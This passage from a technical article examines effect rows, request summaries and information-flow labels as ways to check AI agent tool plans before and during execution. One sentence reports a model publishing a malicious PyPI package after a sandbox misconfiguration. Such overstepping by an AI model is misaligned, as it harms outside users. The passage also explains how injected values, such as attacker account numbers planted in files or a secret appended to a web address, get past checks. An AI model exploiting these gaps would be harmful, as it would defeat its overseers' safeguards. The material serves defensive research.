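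Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all plans never use a shell and the other half use it in 10 percent of their steps. The average is 5 percent, so the formula gives a 30-step plan a 21 percent chance of keeping a useful row. The true figure is 52 percent, because every plan in the first half keeps its row. Shell use ranges from none in *IdeaTrail* to 88 percent on DABStep, so these differences are probably the formula's largest source of error in practice. The formula is more useful when applied to one kind of work than to an average over all agents.

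### Declaring less than a shell can do

An easy way to avoid all these rejections is to give `shell` a shorter row than it should have. If the catalogue listed it as ⟨repo.read⟩, plan C would have the same three labels as plan A, and the check would accept it. But the check would also accept this plan:

```
page = fetch_page(advisories)
code = read_repo("billing")
write_report(page, code)
shell("rm -r billing")
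```

The last line deletes the billing code, so this is a miss. The short declaration trades false alarms for misses.

Ordinary use would soon violate the short declaration. Baumann and colleagues found that the last call before an agent replied to the user was most often a git command that committed or pushed its work, and a push modifies a remote repository.

Some tools that don't look like shells also run commands. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found about 1,410 servers whose code refers to operating-system commands and 1,482 with calls associated with code injection, in which a program runs outside text as code. Many of these tools may be harmless. A tool that always runs the same command can have a short row, but one that inserts unchecked text from the plan into the command may need a full row.

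Automatic checks don't reliably find such cases. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scanner's static analysis found nothing in the seven written in JavaScript, including one that passed text straight to a function that runs it as code. Watching the servers run in a sandbox exposed all seven. But a test run shows only the effects that happen during it, so it can prove that a declared row is missing an effect but not that the row is complete.

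### Lists of permitted commands

An allowlist limits the shell to a set of known tools. If `shell` may run only `date` and `git diff`, its row is the union of their rows, which is ⟨repo.read⟩. The declaration that was false for an unrestricted shell is now true, as long as something blocks all other commands and dangerous options. The check can then accept plan C, and the runtime refuses to run `rm`.

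Odersky and colleagues concede that when an agent starts an external process in TACIT, their system for type-checking agents' code, the compiler doesn't check that process, so the static guarantee is only as good as the allowlist of commands. They advise listing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and the build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

Even allowing `sbt` may be too permissive, because a project's build file can contain ordinary Scala code. An agent that can edit the build file and then run `sbt` can run almost any program. The same applies to language interpreters, which agents use often. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, `python3` made up 37 to 39 percent of the shell commands that the Qwen model ran on DABStep. Leaving `python3` off the list would block more than a third of those commands, but including it permits nearly everything.

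A list of commands would also have to be long. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, up to 66 percent of one model's shell commands were either outside the 12 most common ones or ones the researchers' parser could not handle. Each command added to the list needs a correct row, and the row of `shell` contains the labels of every command on the list, even if a plan uses only `date`.

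The runtime has to check the whole line, because agents often join commands, for example by sending the output of one into another. The best-equipped agent in *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) ran an average of 14.1 commands in 10.4 steps, so a rule that checked only the start of each line would miss some of them.

### Analysing the command before it runs

A more precise method infers a separate row for each command. Plan C's program contains the text "date", so an analyser could read it before the run and give that call an empty row. This would distinguish plan C from the plan that deletes the billing code, which an allowlist can do only by blocking `rm` everywhere. This method may suit agent-written scripts, because a model that writes the whole script in advance will often write its shell commands out in full.

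Analysing a command's text stops working when the text depends on an earlier result. If a plan gets a command from a model, a file or a web page and passes it to `shell`, the compiler has no text to analyse and must use the full effect row.

Even a complete command may not be enough to determine its effects. To analyse `python3 clean.py`, an analyser also has to read the Python file, which an earlier step of the same plan may have just written. The shell can also replace a wildcard with a list of files or take a program's name from a variable. An analyser can try to resolve these cases, but to remain sound it has to return ⊤ whenever it fails. The method is therefore likely to help most with short, simple commands and least with scripts.

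### Bounding a step by its environment

A sandbox limits what a process can do, whatever text it receives. If `shell` runs without network access, it can't download a page or send mail. If it is also limited to reading the repository and writing to one reports folder, its row is ⟨repo.read, report.write⟩. Plan C then gets the same row as plan A, and that row is correct for every command as long as the sandbox enforces these limits.

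This is the strongest of these methods, because nobody has to predict what a command will do. But its limits apply to harmless commands as well as harmful ones. In three of Yuan and colleagues' four model settings on GAIA, about a quarter of the shell commands were `curl`, which transfers data over the network. These commands would fail in a sandbox without a connection. An agent could have two shells, one with network access and one without, and use the first only when necessary. The plan's row would then show which shell it used.

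The row is only as accurate as the sandbox's configuration. Tan and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5 was told during a cybersecurity test that it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the public internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, which affected outside users. A row based on the intended configuration would have omitted network access, and a policy check would have accepted the plan.

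Files can also carry effects out of a sandbox. A command with no network access could write a script into the reports folder, and another program could later run that script with full access. The sandboxed step's row is still accurate, since the step only wrote a file. The whole plan's row is accurate only if it accounts for whatever later runs the script.

### Replacing the shell with typed tools

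Many shell commands do jobs that a narrower tool could do. The shell calls in Baumann and colleagues' data divide as follows:

| Kind of command | Share of all tool calls |
|---|---|
| files, such as `ls`, `cat` and `rm` | 12.3% |
| git and GitHub | 10.5% |
| building and running code | 5.9% |
| network, such as `ssh` and `curl` | 1.6% |
| others, such as `sed` and `docker` | 15.7% |

If typed tools replaced all the file and git commands, shell calls would fall from 46 to 23 percent of steps, and the chance that a five-step plan avoids the shell would rise from 5 to 27 percent. But a 14-step plan would still have only a 2 to 3 percent chance of avoiding it. To give that plan an even chance, shell calls would have to fall to about 5 percent of steps.

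An agent given typed tools may still use the shell. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) found that coding agents with a set of narrow tools used them throughout a task but often seemed to return to Bash near the end to run tests. A `run_tests` tool would look narrower than Bash, but its accurate effect row would be just as long unless the tests ran in a sandbox, because it runs the repository's code, which the agent may have just changed.

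Removing the shell entirely can make agents less efficient. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that agents doing office work made fewer calls with only Bash than with only typed tools, and that calls succeeded at similar rates. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, Bash also cut the text used for tool calls and their results by more than half. One likely reason is that a single command can repeat an operation many times. A program that calls typed tools in a loop can do the same, so this advantage may be smaller for tool pipelines than for agents that make one call at a time. When Odersky and colleagues had their agent write typed programs, the share of tasks it solved on a software engineering benchmark fell only slightly, from 43.3 to 41.7 percent, although those programs could still run shell commands.

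### Marking an effect as unknown

Gradual effect systems postpone part of the check until run time instead of assuming the worst. Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and Tanter (2014), in *A Theory of Gradual Effect Systems*, let programmers mark an effect as unknown, to help them add effect types to existing code a little at a time. They write in *Gradual Type-and-Effect Systems* (2016) that a purely static system "must settle for conservative checking in order to be decidable", so it has to reject some valid programs.

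"A Theory of Gradual Effect Systems" extends a general framework by Marino and Millstein in which code holds a set of privileges. The check operation tests whether those privileges are enough for an action, and the adjust operation changes the set for different parts of an expression. When an effect is unknown, the compiler rejects the program if no possible effect would make it valid. Otherwise it accepts the program and adds run-time checks where validity is still uncertain.

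If `shell` has an unknown effect, written ?, the example policy gives these results:

| Plan | Row | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan C | web.get, repo.read, report.write, ? | accept with a check | finishes |
| plan A with `shell("rm -r billing")` | web.get, repo.read, report.write, ? | accept with a check | stops before deleting |
| plan B with `shell("date")` | repo.read, mail.send, ? | reject | never starts |

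Adding ? to a row keeps the labels already there, whereas adding ⊤ hides them. The check can therefore still reject plan B when it includes a shell command, because `send_mail` is a known violation whatever the shell does. It also no longer raises a false alarm for plan C.

An unknown effect differs from the variable at the end of an open row. If `shell` had the type ∀μ. string → μ string, the compiler could choose an empty row for μ and treat the shell as having no effects. The compiler may make a similar assumption about an unknown effect, but the program has to test it at run time. Bañados Schwerter and colleagues found unknown effects "significantly more subtle" than the unknown types in earlier gradual systems.

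*Gradual Typing for Effect Handlers* (2023) applies gradual typing to languages with effect handlers, such as Koka. A function with an unknown effect may raise any effect, including one that another module declares and the compiler has never seen. In a tool catalogue, nobody would have to update the shell's row after adding a label such as calendar.read. If an effect occurs where the surrounding code doesn't allow it, the program stops with an error.

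Both designs concern effects that a program performs through its own language. A shell command runs as a separate process, so the language's runtime can't detect when it deletes a file. A sandbox would have to monitor the process and translate its actions into effect labels. This is fairly easy for file.delete, because the process has to go through the operating system to delete the file. It is harder for mail.send, because sending mail through a website may look like any other encrypted connection, and the sandbox might have to block both or allow both.

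A run-time check can also stop a plan halfway. In the second row of the table, the agent has already saved its report when the check blocks the deletion. That does little harm here, but a plan that had already paid a supplier might leave a problem for someone to fix. If almost half of all steps had unknown effects, as in the open-source coding data, nearly every plan of more than a few steps would contain such a step. A check made before the plan runs could still reject some of those plans, but it could almost never approve one without a run-time check as well.

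## Handlers, and summaries that keep the order of requests

In every plan so far, adding a step has either left the row unchanged or made it longer. A row can also shrink if the program intercepts an effect before it reaches the outside world. Shrinking the row can make it more precise, but it also hides requests that a safety policy may need to take into account.

### How catch and run remove labels

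Koka's `catch` runs some code and passes any exception to a recovery function. Leijen gives this typing rule:

- if the code e₁ has type τ and row ⟨exn | ε⟩,
- and the recovery function e₂ has type → ε τ and row ε,
- then catch e₁ e₂ has type τ and row ε.

`catch` removes the label exn from the row unless the recovery function can throw too, in which case ε contains another exn. In one of Leijen's examples, a function divides two integers and throws an exception if the second is zero. When it is wrapped in `catch` with a recovery function that returns 0, the wrapped version has an empty row.

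`catch` removes exn even if the code could never have thrown, so it can remove a spurious label as well as a real one. It can also add one:

```
catch({ read_repo("billing") }, function(err) { send_mail(admin, err) })
```

In the example catalogue, the row of `read_repo` has no exn, so the recovery function never runs. But both parts must share the row ε, so ε contains repo.read and mail.send, and the check rejects a plan that only reads. Most real tools can fail, so the mail.send label would usually be accurate, but the check would still reject any plan that reports its errors by e-mail.

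Koka's `run` removes changes to private memory:

- if e has type τ and row ⟨st⟨h⟩ | ε⟩,
- and h does not appear in τ, in ε or in the types of the surrounding variables,
- then run e has type τ and row ε.

The condition on h ensures that no code outside e can reach the memory. For example, if e creates a reference and returns it, the reference's type contains h, so the rule does not apply. Programmers rarely have to write `run`, because the compiler inserts it when it can, as it did for the Fibonacci function.

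Mistakes are easy to make when proving that rules like this one are safe. The current version of Leijen's article corrects a wrong lemma and several faulty proofs in the soundness section of an earlier version.

The `run` rule helps to explain why Koka inferred that almost every function in Leijen's Markdown processor was total. The program passes the full Markdown test suite, and many of its internal functions use mutable memory for speed. One assembles its output in a mutable string builder, and another part of the program collects link definitions in a mutable hash map. Koka gives the helper that appends to the string builder a state effect, but it infers that the function around it is total because the builder never leaves that function.

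Tool pipelines have few effects that `run` could remove. Nobody outside the function can see a private string builder, but a recipient can read an e-mail, and a deleted file is gone for everyone. The nearest equivalent to the string builder might be a scratch directory that the runtime creates for one plan and deletes afterwards.

### Handlers for any effect

A handler, such as `catch`, has a clause for each operation it intercepts. The clause can resume the interrupted code with a result or abandon it. Leijen describes a function that reads a name from the user and prints a greeting. Under a handler that always supplies the name "there", the function prints "Hello there" without asking the user.

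A handler removes the label of the effect it intercepts from the row and adds any effects of its own clauses. In an example from *The Koka Programming Language* (Leijen, 2024), a function emits the items of a list one by one through an effect called `yield`. The handler prints each item, so the row loses `yield` and gains `console`.

Leijen proves that only handlers can discard an effect label. Leijen also points out that a program without the exn label may still throw an exception that `catch` handles. For a program p with handlers, E(p) therefore has to count only the effects that get past every handler.

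### A dry run that hides a write

In ETAS, a language by Tan and colleagues, agents, tools and flows (ordinary functions that connect agents and tools) are language constructs that the compiler checks. When a program requests an operation, such as changing a file, either a handler or the host (the system running the program) responds. Each row is a finite set of operations, and the row for successive steps is the union of their rows.

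Suppose some code has the row E, and a handler intercepts the operations in the set H. If the handler's own clauses have the row Eₕ, the handled code has the row

(E − H) ∪ Eₕ

The main example in the paper is a repository review. An agent reads the code and proposes a patch, and a flow called `apply` then asks a person to approve it. In simplified form, with shorter names than the paper uses, the flow is:

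```
function apply(patch) {
  if (ask_approval(patch)) then write_patch(patch)
}
```

Its row is ⟨approval, write⟩. To preview a patch, the program runs `apply` under a handler called `DryRun`, which intercepts the write and resumes immediately without changing any file. Here H is {write} and Eₕ is empty, so the row becomes

({approval, write} − {write}) ∪ ∅ = {approval}

The write has disappeared from the row, although the program still requests it. The row is an accurate bound on what reaches the host, since the preview changes no files. But it gives no warning if someone deletes the approval step:

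| Program | Row | Requests when the person says yes | Changes files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply`, live | approval, write | approval, write | yes |
| `apply`, dry run | approval | approval, write | no |
| `apply` without the approval step, dry run | empty | write | no |

The last program has the shortest row, but in live use it would change files without asking anyone. A team that tested its plans in preview mode and checked only their rows would miss the mistake.

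Tan and colleagues describe two other edits that leave rows unchanged. If the reviewing agent, which should only read, requests a write under `DryRun`, its row still contains only the read operation. If `apply` requests the write before the approval, its row is still ⟨approval, write⟩, because a row does not record order.

Previews also go wrong in existing tools. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about Aider, a coding assistant, from a user who wanted to see a patch before applying it. The option to show changes also modified the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch. A handler can avoid this by saving the proposed patch when it intercepts the write.

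### Request summaries

ETAS computes a request summary alongside each row. The summary describes the sequences of operations that the code may request, and a handler does not remove anything from it. The notation resembles regular expressions:

- 1 means no requests.
- A; B means the requests of A followed by those of B.
- A ⊔ B means the requests of either A or B.
- A* means the requests of A repeated any number of times, including zero.
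- A ∥ B means the requests of A and B mixed together, with each keeping its own order.
- pref(A) means any sequence in A, or the beginning of one.

The typing rules build the row and the summary together:

| Code | Row | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| one request for op | {op} | op |
| step 1, then step 2 | E₁ ∪ E₂ | A₁; A₂ |
| either step 1 or step 2 | E₁ ∪ E₂ | A₁ ⊔ A₂ |
| code under a handler | (E − H) ∪ Eₕ | pref(A ∥ Aₕ*) |

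If a stands for an approval request and w for a write request, `apply` has the summary a; (1 ⊔ w). This summary contains the sequences a and aw, and the person's answer determines which one occurs.

Like a row, a summary is an upper bound, so it may include sequences of requests that never happen. Tan and colleagues prove that the requests of any finished run form one of the summary's sequences, and that those of an unfinished run form the beginning of one. They also prove that every operation the host carries out is in the row. They assume that the program can affect the outside world only through the host.

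A straight plan's summary gets longer with every call, so summaries don't fill up as rows do. There are 6²⁰ (about 3.7 quadrillion) possible sequences of 20 calls to the six tools, and each has a different summary, whereas the example catalogue allows only 32 rows.

### How a handler's requests enter the summary

Each part of pref(A ∥ Aₕ*) allows for something a handler might do. The star is there because the handler's clauses, summarized by Aₕ, may run any number of times. The ∥ interleaves their requests with those of the handled code, because a clause may make requests between any two of the handled code's requests. The pref adds every prefix of the resulting sequences, because a clause may end the handled code early.

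`DryRun` makes no requests of its own, so Aₕ is 1 and the preview's summary is pref(a; (1 ⊔ w)), which contains the empty sequence, a, and aw. Because the summary still includes the write request, a rule about writes applies to the preview as well as to the live run.

ETAS lets a handler resume the interrupted code at most once for each request, while Koka sets no limit. In one of Leijen's examples, a handler for coin flips resumes the program twice at each flip, once with each result, so a program with two flips reaches its end four times. If the program sent an e-mail at the end, it would send four, but its row would be the same as if it sent one. A summary for such a program would have to allow for whole sections running more than once.

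### Turning a rule about order into an automaton

An ETAS programmer writes a policy as a list of clauses, which can permit an operation, forbid it or require another operation before it. The rule for `apply` is that every write request must come after an approval request. The compiler translates this into the set of permitted sequences:

P = 1 ⊔ a; (a ⊔ w)*

The program may request nothing, or it may request an approval and then any mixture of approvals and writes. From P, the compiler builds a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one request at a time. This one has three states:

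| Current state | After an approval request | After a write request |
|---|---|---|
| no approval yet | approval requested | violation |
| approval requested | approval requested | approval requested |
| violation | violation | violation |

Each state represents the continuations that the policy still permits. At the start, the program may stop or request approval. After an approval request, it may perform any sequence of the two operations. If it writes before requesting approval, no later operation can repair the violation, so the automaton stays in the last state.

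### Proved, rejected or left to a monitor

Before the program runs, the compiler works out which states the automaton can reach by reading the sequences in the summary. There may be infinitely many sequences, but the automaton has only a few states, so the search always finishes. There are three possible outcomes:

- If no sequence ends in a violation, the compiler has proved that the program obeys the policy.
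- If every sequence ends in a violation, it rejects the program.
- If only some do, it accepts the program but keeps the automaton as a run-time monitor.

Tan and colleagues work through an example of each:

| Summary | Sequences | States reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| a; (1 ⊔ w) | a, aw | approval requested | proved |
| w; a | wa | violation | rejected |
| (a; w) ⊔ (w; a) | aw, wa | approval requested, violation | monitor |

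The third summary could come from a program with two branches, one of which makes the requests in the wrong order. The monitor checks each request before a handler or the host acts on it, so on the faulty branch it stops the program before the write. Like the checks for unknown effects, the monitor may stop a plan halfway. An approval system meant to let plans run unattended should therefore treat "proved" and "accepted with a monitor" as different results.

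Rules about order can help with shell commands. Suppose a policy counts every shell command as a possible write and requires an earlier approval request. Plan C's row has all five labels wherever the shell call comes, but a summary can list the call as one request at the point where it occurs. If the plan requests approval before its first shell command, the compiler can prove that it obeys the policy, however many steps follow the approval request.

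However, this rule is weak, because one approval request permits any number of later writes. A finite automaton could require a new request for each write by returning to its initial state after every write. ETAS's policy clauses can't express this, because they can only require one operation to occur somewhere before another.

The rule also doesn't check whether approval was granted. A program that requests approval, receives a "no" and writes anyway has the sequence aw, which the policy permits. In the example, the `if` in `apply` prevents this. The host separately checks file permissions and consent for the particular patch before it changes anything. That check depends on arguments and data flow, which the names and order of the requests don't include.

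### Where summaries lose precision

Mixing a handler's requests into a summary can add sequences that never happen. Suppose the dry-run handler saves each proposed patch in a report, with a request r, and the policy requires approval before both w and r. The handler runs only when it intercepts a write, so the possible sequences for a finished run are a and awr. But the summary pref((a; (1 ⊔ w)) ∥ r*) also allows r to come first, because the rule doesn't record that r is a response to w. Under the formal rules, the compiler can't prove that the program is safe, so it keeps a monitor even though the program never violates the policy.

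Keeping intercepted requests can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a plan requests writes without asking for approval, and a handler intercepts each one, asks a person, and passes the write to the host only if the person says yes. A person then approves every change to a file. But the sequence of requests is waw, where the first w is the plan's original request, so the monitor stops the program at once. The programmer can avoid this by having the plan request a different operation, such as `propose_write`, which the handler turns into an approval request and a write.

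A summary that uses a star for repetition doesn't record how many times a loop runs. If a plan asks for approval of each file in a list and then writes them all together, a natural summary is a*; w. This allows w alone, which is what happens when the list is empty. If the list always has at least one file, that sequence can't occur, but the summary doesn't rule it out, so the compiler keeps a monitor. For the same reason, a starred summary can't establish that a loop sends at most 20 messages.

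Recursive functions can have even less precise summaries. ETAS turns loops into recursive functions and checks the body of each one against a summary supplied for the whole function. The rules allow this summary to be ℰ*, where ℰ is the set of every operation in the program. This catch-all covers any operations in any order, even for functions that never finish, so it resembles the full row of a shell. A loop that only reads files could have the much narrower summary read*, so precision depends on the summary supplied. Even a catch-all doesn't break the approval rule if an approval request always comes before the loop and the policy permits all the operations.

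A model that chooses its own tools causes a similar problem. If an agent can both request approval and write, a sound summary has to allow the two operations in any order, so the compiler needs a monitor. In the review example, the model can only read, and the flow's code determines the order of approval and writing, so the compiler can prove the rule without predicting what the model will do.

A callable specification in ETAS gives the parameter and result types that a function must have, and it can also limit the function's effect row. If the programmer omits the limit, the specification allows every operation, which can be too permissive. For example, a specification for a step that takes and returns a string would allow `send_mail` as well as `read_repo`. The Model Context Protocol makes a similar assumption about unannotated tools, but there it makes a client more cautious.

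The compiler is sometimes more precise than the formal rules. The handler rule always includes the empty sequence, because the handled code might end before making any request. So if a program requests a forbidden write that a handler intercepts, the formal check still finds the empty sequence acceptable and may leave the program to a monitor. Tan and colleagues report that their compiler rejects the program because it detects that the request is certain to happen.

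### How Tan and colleagues tested the checks

Tan and colleagues wrote a coding agent called Nomo in ETAS and tested the part that decides whether to read a file or search the source code. This part makes up 1,417 of the agent's 7,671 lines and spans 24 files. They left its decision logic unchanged but used handlers to supply prepared model replies and tool results. In normal use, the code needs the host for the model, the file system and the console. Under the handlers, it needed the host only for the console, but its summary still listed all three kinds of intercepted operation.

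The tests covered ten scenarios with fixed replies. Four finished normally and six stopped with a refusal at the expected point, and all ten produced the expected sequence of requests. The handlers intercepted 19 requests in total: 12 model calls, five file reads and two searches. The compiler also rejected two incompatible versions of the code, one with the wrong return type and one with an effect outside its declared row.

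A separate test used six small programs, each with typed approval and repository operations:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| approval, then write | accepted |
| the same program under a dry-run handler | accepted |
| write without approval | rejected |
| write, then approval | rejected |
| intercepted write under a read-only policy | rejected |
| write with no handler and an empty declared row | rejected |

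The most informative case is the intercepted write under a read-only policy, which a check of the row alone would have accepted because the handler removes the write from the row. The two programs with a missing or late approval show that the compiler also enforces the order of requests, which a check of the row alone can't do.

Tan and colleagues also checked the automata's design with an independent Python program. The program built automata for 384 policies over three operations and compared their verdicts with a direct reading of each policy, on every sequence of up to six requests. All 419,712 comparisons agreed. This is good evidence that the translation from policies to automata is correct, but the check didn't cover the summaries that the compiler infers from real code.

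These are the developers' own tests of whether the checks work as intended, and they don't measure how precision changes with pipeline length. The ten scenarios averaged only about two intercepted requests each. The tests also don't show how often the compiler could prove that an ordinary agent-written plan obeys a policy, or how often it would need a monitor. Tan and colleagues created 26 longer workflows (231 to 311 lines each), but used them to measure how much compiler optimisations reduced running time.

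## Arguments and data flow, which a row does not record

A request summary shows which operations a plan may request and in what order. Like a row, it leaves out the values the plan passes to those operations, and a plan can leak a secret through a value alone.

### A leak through a web address

Plan D reads a private key from the repository, adds it to the end of a web address and downloads the page:

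```
key = read_repo("private/key")
page = fetch_page(site + key)
write_report(page, key)
```

The site's operator can now read the key in the server's log. Plan D's row is ⟨repo.read, web.get, report.write⟩, the same as plan A's, so the check accepts plan D.

Under the definition used so far, plan D counts as safe, because it can't send mail or delete a file. Suppose the company adds a rule that repository contents may go into its own reports but not to anyone outside. Plan D breaks this rule, so accepting it is a miss.

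Better inference can't help, because both rows are already exact:

R(A) = E(A) = E(D) = R(D)

A check that uses only the row must give the same result for any two plans with equal rows. Plans A and B have equal rows under Koka's broad labels for files and the network, but finer labels could distinguish them. Plans A and D call the same three tools, so their rows would be equal even if every tool had its own label.

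The order of requests helps a little. Plan A downloads the page before it reads the code, so a policy could forbid `fetch_page` after `read_repo`. This would stop plan D, but it would also reject plan A with its first two lines swapped, even though the code would still go only into the report.

### Bounding a call's arguments

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, point out that an attacker who controls a call's arguments can change its effect without changing the tool. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report. The agent has to look up the address, and the same lookup may return an attacker's planted instruction to use a different one. The plan has the label mail.send no matter who receives the report.

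TraceGrant distinguishes between arguments that determine what an effect reaches, such as a recipient, an account, an amount or a file path, and those that carry content, such as the body of a message. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model turns the user's request and the tool descriptions into a contract. Fixed rules then check the contract for errors such as a missing source for a recipient. Besides the permitted kinds of effect, the contract bounds:

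- the people, accounts and resources that an effect may reach
- the values of the important arguments, or the lookups that may supply them
- the number of calls
- the steps that must come first, and the results that count as finishing the task.

TraceGrant checks every call that would change something outside the agent. For example, the recipient must come from the user's request or from a lookup that the contract permits. If the lookup returns several people, a fixed rule must choose among them, because a choice by the model doesn't count as evidence. TraceGrant then approves one call with those exact arguments, and the approval expires once the agent has used it. These checks happen at run time because a compiler couldn't determine the recipient in advance.

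None of the 949 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against TraceGrant, compared with 9.6 percent against the same agent without a defence. On Agent Security Bench, a second test of agents under attack, none of 400 succeeded, compared with 85 percent without a defence. With TraceGrant, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks without attacks (80.7 percent on AgentDojo, down from 85.3) but more under attack (77.3 percent, up from 73.1). Tasks took 32 percent longer on AgentDojo and 41 percent longer on Agent Security Bench.

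The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence for the argument checks than it seems, because only 0.76 percent of the attacks succeeded even when Liao and colleagues switched off the checks on individual calls. In a more direct test, they submitted 82 unauthorised calls straight to the checker. Each call had a valid format but a wrong source, too wide a scope, the wrong place in the task or one repetition too many. TraceGrant rejected them all, whereas the version without these checks let 88.6 percent through.

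They also ran 100 high-risk cases in which the attacker knew the design and could read the contract. Two attacks succeeded:

- A user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker had put their own account number in the file. The contract allowed the recipient to come from that file, so every check passed.
- A landlord's notice announced a new rent and gave the attacker's account number. The contract covered the amount but not the recipient, which was an optional argument of the payment tool.

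The second failure resembles a tool that omits an effect from its declared row, and a more complete contract would fix it. The first is harder to fix because the value was false even though it came from the right source. Liao and colleagues suggest authenticating individual fields or comparing several sources.

TraceGrant would probably not stop plan D, because it checks tools that change something outside the agent, and `fetch_page` appears only to read. Liao and colleagues also leave the confidentiality of message contents to other tools that follow data from one step to the next.

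### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data instead of code. In the simplest version, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, the label L marks public data and H marks secret data. When a program combines two values, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both:

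L ⊔ L = L  L ⊔ H = H  H ⊔ H = H

A label can also be the set of people allowed to read something. The join is then the intersection of the sets, so if Ana and Ben can read one document and Ben and Cleo can read another, only Ben can read a summary of both. Many systems add a second label that records whether an outsider could have written the data, which helps them resist planted instructions.

For the repository agent, `read_repo` returns data labelled H, `fetch_page` accepts only arguments labelled L, and `write_report` accepts either.

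| Plan | Argument of `fetch_page` | Its label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `advisories` | L | accept |
| A with its first two lines swapped | `advisories` | L | accept |
| D | `site + key` | L ⊔ H = H | reject |

This gives the right answer in all three cases, and a program can compute it without running the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes a checker that goes through a plan line by line before execution and joins the labels of everything each step depends on.

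A step can also depend on secret data through the conditions under which it runs. Consider a plan that downloads one page if the key starts with "a" and another page if it doesn't. Neither address contains the key, but the site's owner can learn whether it starts with "a" from which page is requested. SPA therefore treats every step in the body of a loop over secret data as dependent on that data. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, tracks labels at run time and aims for a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers copied data but not information revealed by which steps run. They argue that this is enough to stop most practical attacks.

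### Label creep

Tracking becomes much less precise when data passes through a language model. An analyser can detect that `site + key` contains the key, but it can't determine which parts of a long prompt influenced a model's answer. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only safe assumption at present is that the answer carries the labels of every input. Rows had the same problem when a model chose its own tools.

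An agent's conversation makes this worse because it keeps growing. Once the agent has read one private file, everything it writes after that gets the label H, even the address of a public page. In practice this amounts to the crude rule that forbids `fetch_page` after `read_repo`. Researchers call this spread of restrictive labels "label creep". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data has every label, so the labels can no longer be used to tell data apart.

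The more an agent reads, the less likely its conversation is to stay public, just as a longer plan is less likely to avoid general-purpose steps. Labels and rows both combine by joins, which for rows means union, so adding a step cannot make either less restrictive. *APPA* (2026) shows that with finitely many labels, the label of an agent's run can change only a limited number of times.

A label can apply to a single value, whereas a row applies to the whole plan. Suppose a plan reads one secret and then downloads 20 pages from fixed addresses. If the system labels each variable separately, all 20 addresses stay public, however long the plan is. Labels accumulate only when values are computed from other values. In a pipeline where every step uses the previous step's result, the last value carries the labels of all the sources, so its label can grow as a row does.

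Effects and data labels are also removed differently. A handler can remove an effect from a row because it intercepts that effect. Lowering a data label, known as declassification, requires someone to decide that the result no longer reveals the secret, and a wrong decision causes a leak. For example, a count of the files in a directory may be harmless, while a summary of one file may not be.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents without declassification. They generated 500 random tasks for each length from 4 to 20 tool calls, made one call in each task sensitive, and divided the calls among five agents. An agent that received or passed on sensitive data kept the H label from then on. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under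 the H label.

They compared each arrangement with an ideal one, in which agents that need each other's results communicate directly. The gap widened as tasks got longer. In a later test with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, the share of H calls exceeded the ideal by about 5 percentage points when all messages went through a central agent and by about 3 points when the agents formed a ring. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

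Even the ideal arrangement had some spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't replace declassification. Their simulation used no language model and measured labels, not task completion. A call with an H label may be acceptable, as `write_report` is in plan A, so these figures don't show how many tasks would fail.

### What tracking costs in completed tasks

FIDES slows label creep by keeping sensitive results out of the model's context. When a tool result would raise the context's label, the system stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, which then receives the real contents. This is enough when the sequence of calls doesn't depend on the hidden data. If a user asks the agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, however, the calls depend on what the tasks are. FIDES can then use a second,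 isolated model to extract an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The format limits how much information the answer can reveal, so a policy may allow a less restrictive label for it.

Costa and colleagues report that with suitable policies FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a basic planner, by 8 percent with GPT-4o and 16 percent with o1. With the policy checks switched off, hiding data reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3 percent.

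Liao and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they ran FIDES on AgentDojo with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also tested CaMeL, which tracks data labels in its own interpreter for a subset of Python.

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 85.3% | 73.1% | 9.6% |
| CaMeL | 75.3% | 76.4% | 1.5% |
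| FIDES | 56.9% | 53.3% | 0.4% |
| TraceGrant | 80.7% | 77.3% | 0% |

Without an attack, CaMeL lowered performance by 10 percentage points and FIDES lowered it by 28. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, although they used the original code and settings for both. The baselines also seem to differ. Costa and colleagues appear to measure how much hiding data helps once policies are in force, whereas Liao and colleagues compare FIDES with an agent that has no policies. Together, the results suggest that hiding data recovers some of the tasks that strict labels block, but that the remaining loss can be large and depends on the model and policy.

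Two proposals would make labels less restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites work by Siddiqui and colleagues that derives more permissive labels from the inputs that influenced an answer. Both could reduce false alarms, but an estimate of influence can be wrong, so labels may lose some of the certainty that makes them attractive.

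### Classified data in TACIT

TACIT, the system by Odersky and colleagues, uses effect bounds to control data. The agent writes programs in Scala 3, and the type of each function lists the capabilities it may use. If `net` is the capability for network access, a function that takes and returns text has one of these types:

- `String ->{net} String` may use the network.
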